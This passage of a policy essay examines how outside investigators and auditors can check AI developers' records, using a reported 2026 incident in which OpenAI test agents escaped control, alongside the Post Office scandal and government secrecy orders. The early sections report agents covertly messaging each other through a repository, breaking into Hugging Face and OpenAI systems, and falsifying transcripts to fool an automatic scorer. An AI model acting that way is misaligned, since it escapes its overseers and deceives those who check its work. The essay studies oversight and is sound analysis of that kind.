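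Those exclusions covered some of the most awkward facts, which we know only because OpenAI disclosed them in its own technical report. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a software repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July another alert led OpenAI to take the compromised repository offline, but the managers responsible for incidents did not grasp what the message board meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. On 19 July agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Wijk and colleagues did not see this account before OpenAI published it, and checking it was outside their remit.

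### How the investigators got their records

For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were a poor basis for general conclusions, because OpenAI's idea of what an intrusion looked like determined which runs the investigators saw. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for any agent that had accessed the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI also handed over about 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators could ask for more data, and they spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

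Wijk and colleagues then tested whether the set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

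This is a good method, and an investigator could use it on an access log by checking the log against electricity use or door records. It is much better at finding large gaps than small ones. Suppose a company withholds a share m of the transcripts, and every transcript accounts for the same number of messages. The chance that a sample of 100 messages includes at least one from a withheld transcript is

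1 − (1 − m)^100.

If the company holds back 5% of the transcripts, the test has an over 99% chance of detecting the gap. If it holds back one transcript out of 1,300, the chance is about 7%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held back any, but hiding one night's misuse by an executive would leave a small gap like the second. The test also needs a second record that the company has not edited. Here, both records came from OpenAI, which stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they relied on that statement.

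The agents had falsified some of the records. At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained actions that the agents had deliberately misreported. According to the agents' own reasoning, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer and not a human reader, but the investigators were relying on the same records. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Better forgeries would have been harder to notice, so neither OpenAI nor its outside investigators could be sure they had found them all.

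The analysis depended on OpenAI too. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

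### What OpenAI could take out, and what the critics said

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except a general description of the scope and terms. It cut some details of how the main model was trained and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they had not been able to describe, and they wrote that it had not. This protects readers reasonably well, since a company that cuts something damaging has to accept a public note about it, but it doesn't help with information the investigators never received.

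On 28 July, the day before the work started, METR had published a list of what such an inquiry needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators got interviews and most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either, and investigating the training was out of scope.

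The harshest critics consider the result barely independent. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), pointed to the six days on site and the heavy use of unreliable AI agents, and concluded that it was not a complete study. That criticism is fair, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge much the same limits. But the visits were still useful. The investigators twice complained about incomplete data and received more, and they published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

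OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. The suspects were AI agents, the attack was already public, and the company needed to know what its models had done. If the suspect were a chief executive who had used an unguarded model at night, he might also be the person deciding on a second visit.

### Hugging Face had records of its own

OpenAI did not discover the break-in. OpenAI's timeline shows how late it was:

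| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who did it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to odd behaviour in a test, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |
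| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

For four days after the disclosure, OpenAI had the fullest records of the attack but did not know that it was responsible. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because it knew that an attacker had taken them. During its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

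Hugging Face could therefore describe the attack without OpenAI's permission. It reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were to blame. Hugging Face published its full account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini found Hugging Face's account more technical. It included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely prose and omitted the instructions its researchers had used. If OpenAI had denied everything, it would have had to explain away evidence it had never controlled.

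Haeberlen and colleagues' PeerReview can expose a fault in this situation because the misbehaviour reached an honest party that kept records. But a victim may notice nothing and find out only when the developer decides to tell it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the Hugging Face affair prompted admissions of similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control. Outsiders can check an incident like the Hugging Face attack against the victim's evidence, but if no victim recorded the incident, they have only what the company hands over.

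### The Post Office and Fujitsu

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the harm that can result when one side of a dispute controls the data. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that the computer company Fujitsu supplied and ran. Horizon often reported shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who managed the branches make up the difference. It also prosecuted many of them itself for theft or false accounting. By 2015 it and other prosecutors had obtained more than 900 convictions in cases that involved Horizon data.

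Fujitsu kept a detailed audit record of what had happened on each branch's terminals, but a subpostmaster who thought the figures were wrong could not search it. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts, but the contract limited how many it could have each year, and it often pursued people without looking at any extracts. English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it had not, so a subpostmaster had to find a fault in a system whose records only the Post Office and Fujitsu could read.

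An early outside investigation failed on several of the six questions. In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight. In 2013 the firm publicised two defects in Horizon that had affected dozens of branches. But the Post Office paid the investigators, disputed the scope of their remit and would not give them full access to its prosecution files. It ended their work in March 2015. Second Sight was by all accounts honest and stubborn, which helped the subpostmasters' campaign a great deal, but it could not force anyone to hand over documents.

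About 550 subpostmasters then sued. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. Some of these changes would have looked as if the subpostmaster had made them, so an honest reader of the record could have blamed the wrong person.

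Until July 2015, Fujitsu's log of its most privileged users recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between. By the time a court looked into it, nobody could recover the missing details. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a log showing that an executive opened an unguarded model at 1:10 a.m. and closed it at 4:10, but not what he asked it to do.

The subpostmasters made progress because a court could order the other side to disclose documents and answer questions. The Post Office had resisted giving them Fujitsu's list of known errors, which turned out to be important evidence. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, also helped them and testified about the remote changes. Without him, they would have found it much harder to know what to ask for.

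The government set up a public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, and in 2021 gave it legal powers to compel evidence. The Post Office still disclosed material late, so in July 2023 Williams had to postpone the testimony of Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had helped convict subpostmasters. In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

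The subpostmasters had one advantage over an outsider who suspects an AI developer. Each knew she had not taken the money, so she knew the record was wrong even when she couldn't prove it. Similarly, a domain owner in CT recognises a certificate she never ordered. If a developer's log omits a chief executive's session, there may be no outsider with any reason to dispute the log.

### METR at Anthropic

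By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had acted very differently on their September promises of employee-like access for independent evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in, or depend financially on, the company they assess, and says it wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the practical terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without asking first. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged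 information and certain details of how its models are built.

METR can also say publicly what kind of thing Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has told its staff that they are welcome to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of three access levels. Those on the middle level see less but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

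This is a large improvement on the six days at OpenAI in scope, redaction and publication. An investigator with an employee's access can also choose which records to examine instead of requesting a dataset. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The daily routine is comparable, but a regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them, and Anthropic chose METR itself.

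How much METR could learn about an executive's misuse depends on what Anthropic's risk teams can see. If those teams can read the unedited records of who used which model with which privileges, METR should be able to read them too, given comparable access. If the records are restricted to a security team, that access may not be enough.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations involved, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each have different terms.

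Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has been the most open about its arrangement with a developer. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says it will not have employee-like access, and that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027.

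A would-be usurper with privileged access inside the company would most want to use an unreleased model, but the pilot's ban on publishing results about internal models would keep those results from the public. The board committee would receive them, which is useful as long as it is willing to act against the people who run the company.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they will look at whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, in tests and in internal use. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The strictest rules in the deal cover conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish information from these conversations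 unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If someone not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under rules like these, the head of infrastructure who was ordered to leave the chief executive's project out of the log could not tell an assessor about it in confidence, and the assessor could not publish what she said without the company's confirmation or proof from another source.

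Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks well of the assessors, but argues that the programme does not meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

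METR's terms at OpenAI are better in some ways. It will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and it can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI says METR will be able to read transcripts from the training and records from the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. These are raw records of a sort, but they concern what a model did in training. Goodfire, whose researchers study the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

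OpenAI's list of what it may share with assessors includes model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not records of which employees used a model and with what privileges. The omission is understandable because the companies set up these programmes after AI agents got out of control. An assessor looking for a disloyal model might also find evidence that an executive is disloyal, but her access was not designed for that.

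### Auditors whom the developer hires

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of oversight it calls for: internal controls on the companies' models, an internal team that checks the controls, outside auditors who assess whether the controls and detection systems work, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describe it as a light approach that the president himself called self-policing.

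At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The internal controls are supposed to make sure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, so the concern is again what models do rather than who uses them.

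An audit can still be useful when the developer hires the auditor. Financial auditors also work for the companies they check, and they still catch errors. But a financial auditor can confirm a company's balance with its bank, while an auditor of an access log has no comparable outside source. The accord commits the companies to having their controls assessed but gives an auditor no right to see the raw access records, so she would have to get that right in her contract with the developer.

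Miles Brundage and colleagues had proposed a more demanding scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous checks that are meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers in general, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. That seems realistic about what auditors can do now. But when the suspect controls the log, resistance to deception is what matters, and the scale includes it only at the top level.

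The table applies the six questions to four of the AI arrangements and, for comparison, to the Post Office inquiry.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditor under the accord | Post Office inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer | The government |
| Who pays? | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | METR, if it follows its usual policy | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | The developer | The government |
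| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | Broad: risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement | The accord, in outline | The government |
| Who selects the records? | OpenAI, with more on request | METR, within its access | OpenAI, with more on request | Not specified | The inquiry, which can compel disclosure |
| Who may redact? | OpenAI, for anything non-public | Anthropic, in limited categories | OpenAI, by request, for anything non-public | Not specified | The chair or a minister, under rules set by law |
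| Who decides on publication? | The investigators | METR | Transluce, except on internal models | Not specified | The government, which has to publish the report |

The Post Office inquiry isn't fully independent either, since the government that set it up also owns the Post Office. It differs in that the Post Office and Fujitsu could not lawfully refuse to hand over documents.

American authorities have begun to use powers of this kind on AI developers. California's lawsuit should allow the state to demand documents from OpenAI. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. A legal order can obtain raw access records that a developer would never show to an outsider it had invited, and anyone who destroys them afterwards risks prosecution.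 It is therefore the strongest tool an investigator has for examining recorded sessions. If the developer left a session out of the log, the investigator's best chance is to question under oath the employee who was told to omit it, if she can identify that person.

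## Government pressure on a developer that keeps its own log

A government that can force a developer to open its access records can also use its powers to keep sessions out of them. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a model without safeguards to plan a hacking operation abroad, or a president's aide wants to use it against the opposition. The developer's leaders might log either session if the choice were theirs. Pressure on them can take five forms, which rest on different laws and affect the log differently.

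| Pressure | The log if the developer complies |
|---|---|
| An order to grant access | Contains an accurate entry for the session |
| An order to keep the access secret | Contains the entry, but outsiders can't read it |
| An order to omit or falsify entries | Has a gap or an untrue entry |
| Informal pressure through contracts and licences | Depends on what the developer thinks officials want |
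| Government use on its own classified systems | Has nothing about the session, because the developer never saw it |

### Orders to grant access

American wiretap and foreign intelligence laws require communications companies to give the government technical help, and the All Writs Act of 1789 lets judges order other kinds of assistance. Nobody has settled how much help these laws can require. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, and the Justice Department withdrew its request the next month because someone else had unlocked the phone. If the FBI asked an AI developer for a model with its refusals switched off, the developer could repeat Apple's argument that the government can't force a company's engineers to build what it wants. That argument would be weaker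 if the developer already had such a model.

The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might go further. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the act in early 2026 to make Anthropic supply its technology, but a few days later he chose to blacklist the company instead. No court appears to have decided whether the act could make a developer remove a model's safeguards, rather than sell what it already makes.

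In the European Union, the AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this published power with President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order provides for a voluntary preview, in which the government sees certain models before anyone else, but the threshold that determines which models it covers is classified. An outsider who found such a preview in a developer's log would therefore have trouble judging whether it was within the rules.

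Governments can also order a developer to take access away. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive cited national security, and RUSI mentions a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the directive. It cut off all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

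RUSI reported that talks around the G7 summit later in June settled nothing, though the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess how serious such flaws are. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released an updated model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, which suggests that the Fable line was back on the market by then.

The directive could have disrupted the checking of a log, because a foreign evaluator who needed to run Mythos 5 to understand a suspicious session would have lost access overnight. A foreign log operator that held only descriptions and hashes of sessions could have kept working, since it wouldn't have needed the model.

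A court order to grant an agency access does not in itself damage the log, because the agency's session is recorded like any other, with the order listed as its authority. If the developer's system automatically sends entries to a log operator abroad, that operator can publish the entry or keep it for a later inquiry, and an order addressed only to the developer doesn't bind the operator.

### Orders to keep the access secret

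The FBI can use a national security letter to demand subscriber and billing records from a communications company without a judge's approval. The letter usually comes with a gag order. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York, received one in 2004 and sued. He couldn't identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010 or publish the full list of what the FBI had asked for until 2015.

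Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company that objects to a gag order can make the government justify it to a judge. Companies may also publish how many national security demands they receive, but only in broad bands, such as 0 to 249, so a company that has received none can publish the same band as one that has received 200. A federal appeals court upheld the gag rules in 2017, in a case brought by the phone company CREDO Mobile and by Cloudflare, which also runs Certificate Transparency logs.

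Gag orders can mislead legislators as well as the public. Kenneth Carter, a lawyer at Cloudflare, later described a 2014 meeting in which a congressional staff member assured him that the FBI could not legally send a national security letter to a company like his. Cloudflare had received one the year before, but the gag order barred Carter from saying so.

Britain has imposed similar secrecy on Apple. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to comply with warrants. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that companies generally may not confirm that they have received one. Apple's dispute is over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to an iCloud account on the user's own devices, so Apple has no readable data to hand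 over. Apple stopped offering it to new British users in February 2025 and took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

The government argued that even the existence of Apple's claim should stay secret, but the tribunal rejected that argument in April 2025. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), set out this history in a judgment of 19 November. They also quote a letter in which two members of Congress say Britain let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but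 forbade it to discuss the details with Congress.

In that judgment the tribunal confirmed that the government has given Apple a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reported that this ended almost two years of official refusal to confirm it. The notice's contents are still secret, and The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* says that further proceedings will deal with them. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

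The official secrecy lasted that long even though newspapers had reported the notice early on, President Trump had commented on it and British iPhone users had lost a feature. An agency's session with an unguarded model would be much easier to hide, because no customer would notice any change.

A developer under a gag order can still keep an honest log by writing the entry, sealing it and disclosing it when the gag ends. Until then, a reader can't tell whether a sealed entry exists unless the developer is allowed to say so.

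A log operator in another country might not be subject to the gag, but the developer would usually violate it by sending the entry there. If the developer normally sends the operator a signed root every hour, even when nothing has happened, the operator can still notice and report that the roots have stopped. Some companies have tried something similar with warrant canaries, which are regular statements that the company has received no secret order. The company stops publishing them when an order arrives. It is unsettled whether a government can force a company to keep publishing a canary that has become false. Being in another country also gives limited protection, since the British gag applied to Apple, an American company.

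### Orders to omit or falsify entries

In *Certified Lies* (2010), written before Certificate Transparency existed, Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm described an attack in which a government orders a certificate authority (CA) to sign a false certificate, then uses it to pose as a website and read visitors' traffic. The CA may be honest, and its signature on the false certificate is genuine. Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had done this, but they found an American company, Packet Forensics, marketing an interception device whose brochure suggested that customers might load it with keys they had obtained by court order.

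"Certified Lies" proposed a browser add-on called Certlock, which stored the country of a site's certificate authority (CA) and warned the user if a later certificate came from a CA in a different country. It couldn't help when a government compelled a CA in the same country. Certificate Transparency offers more protection because the government would also have to compel the log operators to hide the false certificate, though for many certificates one American court may have authority over all of them. To hide a session from a developer's own access log, a government needs to compel only the developer.

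American law gives the government far more power to order a company to stay silent than to order it to lie. No published statute clearly authorises an order to keep a false record. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. However, some of the relevant court rulings are secret, and a judge might treat leaving an entry out of the log as silence. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies ask a company to help conceal a covert operation, but that provision explicitly excludes false or misleading statements.

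This distinction is hard to apply to a log. If a developer has told the public that its log lists every privileged session, leaving one out makes that statement false. If it has said that the log lists every session except those it is legally required to conceal, the omission is honest, but readers have to assume that some sessions may be missing. A developer that expects such orders should probably choose the second wording, which makes the log weaker as evidence but more likely to be truthful.

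A foreign log operator that holds earlier signed roots can show that an entry was changed, no matter who ordered it, and can refuse to backdate a new entry. But it can't detect a session the developer never reported to it.

### Pressure through contracts and licences

Officials may not need an order to get what they want. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, list some of the federal government's other means of influence. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that a company may guess what officials want and provide it unasked. A developer that guesses officials would rather not appear in its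 access log might exempt their sessions without an order that anyone could later find.

The Constitution limits this kind of pressure, but coercion is hard to prove. Dillingham and colleagues recall that officials under President Biden pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. An appeals court found that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the companies. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to sue), and never decided whether the pressure was legal.

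The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic took place largely in public. According to Anthropic's account in court, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon replied that private suppliers could not dictate how it used technology it had acquired.

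On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label kept military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had given the company no proper chance to respond. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department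 could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government decisions in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the ruling doesn't stop the rest of the federal government from using it.

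This dispute is about what the military may do with Claude, and the directive of 12 June was about who may use two models. Nothing in the published accounts of either suggests that officials asked Anthropic to hide, change or omit a record. The two episodes do show that refusing the government can do a developer serious harm. RUSI argues that a company with a supply chain label has little leverage to turn down a "voluntary" request, and that a standard shared by all developers would make it easier to resist. Anthropic did refuse, however, and it kept its two restrictions and won in one of the two courts.

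A foreign log operator with no federal contracts has less to lose and can keep recording whatever it receives. But it may still depend on American suppliers, for instance by renting servers from an American cloud company. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court over certain government orders to suspend its services. That could somewhat reassure a European operator, though a lawsuit takes time and may fail.

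### Use on the government's own classified systems

When the government runs a model on its own network, the developer may have nothing to log. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could keep secret access to Claude after delivery, but Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems. Anthropic therefore couldn't have recorded what officials did with them. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March Washington Post report that Claude was deeply embedded in the military's systems and that the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

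The government may buy software and run it on a classified network. The disputes are about which uses are lawful and who outside the executive branch may learn of them. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify records in order to hide a violation of the law. But the officials who classify a record are usually the first to judge whether doing so breaks that rule.

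A developer could try to put logging into the contract. The contract might require that the model run only while a logging component is working, and that the records go to an official outside the chain of command. The Pentagon rejected two limits on use, so it would probably resist this requirement too. The Washington ruling might help it argue that such a component is a supply chain risk.

A log operator in another country can do almost nothing here. It receives no data from the classified network, and anyone who sent it some would probably be committing a crime. At most, it could record that the developer had delivered a copy of the weights to the government. Outsiders would then know that the government had a copy that the developer's log did not cover.

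### Who would look for misuse that favours the executive

One might hope that a government agency could check developers' logs. Dillingham and colleagues argue that executive agencies are badly suited to the job when the suspect is in the executive branch. Their essay is about secret loyalties in AI models, but the argument applies to access logs too:

1. The public bodies now in a position to examine frontier models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to the executive branch.
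2. They have good reason to look for misuse that favours a developer or a foreign power.
3. They have no such reason to look for misuse that favours their own superiors.
4. So misuse that favours the executive is likely to go unexamined.

Someone also has to act on what a log reveals. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, points out that only browser vendors can do so effectively in Certificate Transparency. If an access log incriminated a president's aide, that power would belong to federal prosecutors, who work for the president.

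The third step is the weakest because people within the executive branch have different interests. Agencies compete, career officials outlast their superiors, and a new president may be eager to expose what the last one did. An accurate log could therefore be useful even if nobody reads it for four years, provided that the old administration can't destroy it and leaves office.

Inspectors general check agencies from the inside but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 FBI case files and found 17% more national security letters in them than the FBI's central database had recorded. Because of this undercount, the FBI had given Congress figures that were too low. An access log needs this kind of check, which compares the log with separate records of the same events. But the inspector general found those records inside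 the FBI, and a president can remove an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 at once. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Courts are more independent. Lin ruled against the Pentagon, and the British tribunal rejected the Home Office's case for secrecy. In November 2026 another federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, ordered the Pentagon to preserve records of Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology co-led by Elon Musk. The Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but Jackson regarded this as a request for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reported that she was also concerned about documents held by MITRE, the contractor running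 the project, because nobody had told the court how long MITRE keeps its records. A similar order could protect a developer's access log.

A court can act only if somebody brings a case, and a person who doesn't know about a secret session won't sue over it. Even people who do sue may not hear all the evidence. In the Apple case, the tribunal excluded the campaign groups from part of the hearing and both Apple and the groups from another part. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued on behalf of whoever was absent. This is better than hearing only the government, but he couldn't discuss the secret evidence with the people he was arguing for.

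Dillingham and colleagues place more hope in Congress. They want it to set up a technical team with legal authority to test the models the government uses. The team could report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. They think developers might welcome this, since a company under pressure to plant a secret loyalty in a model could reply that the team would find it. A developer could give the same reply when an official asks it to leave something out of its log, but only if the team could detect omissions.

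On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their communications or work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged. Contractors that disobey could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026), though Higham's *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (2026) notes that the penalties aren't automatic. The order came weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers. It applies to any AI developer with a federal contract, so if a committee asked such a company for its log of government sessions, the White House would have to be told and could have the company withhold any part it considered privileged.

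The government can reasonably reply that some secrecy is legitimate. If a suspect learns that the police are reading his messages, he will stop sending them. A public log entry showing that an agency had used an unguarded model overnight on a particular country's air defences could ruin the operation. A British government spokesperson defended the Apple notice by pointing to terrorists and child abusers, and said that strict safeguards apply.

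But secrecy is easier to justify for a single operation than for a standing power. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security whom Martin quotes, argues that a notice that could remove encryption from millions of users should not get the same protection as a live operation. The tribunal found that confirming the notice would give adversaries no information they couldn't find elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a developer should be able to disclose that a government has standing access to its unguarded models, and perhaps how often the government uses it, without revealing what any session was about.

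### Counting secret orders in public

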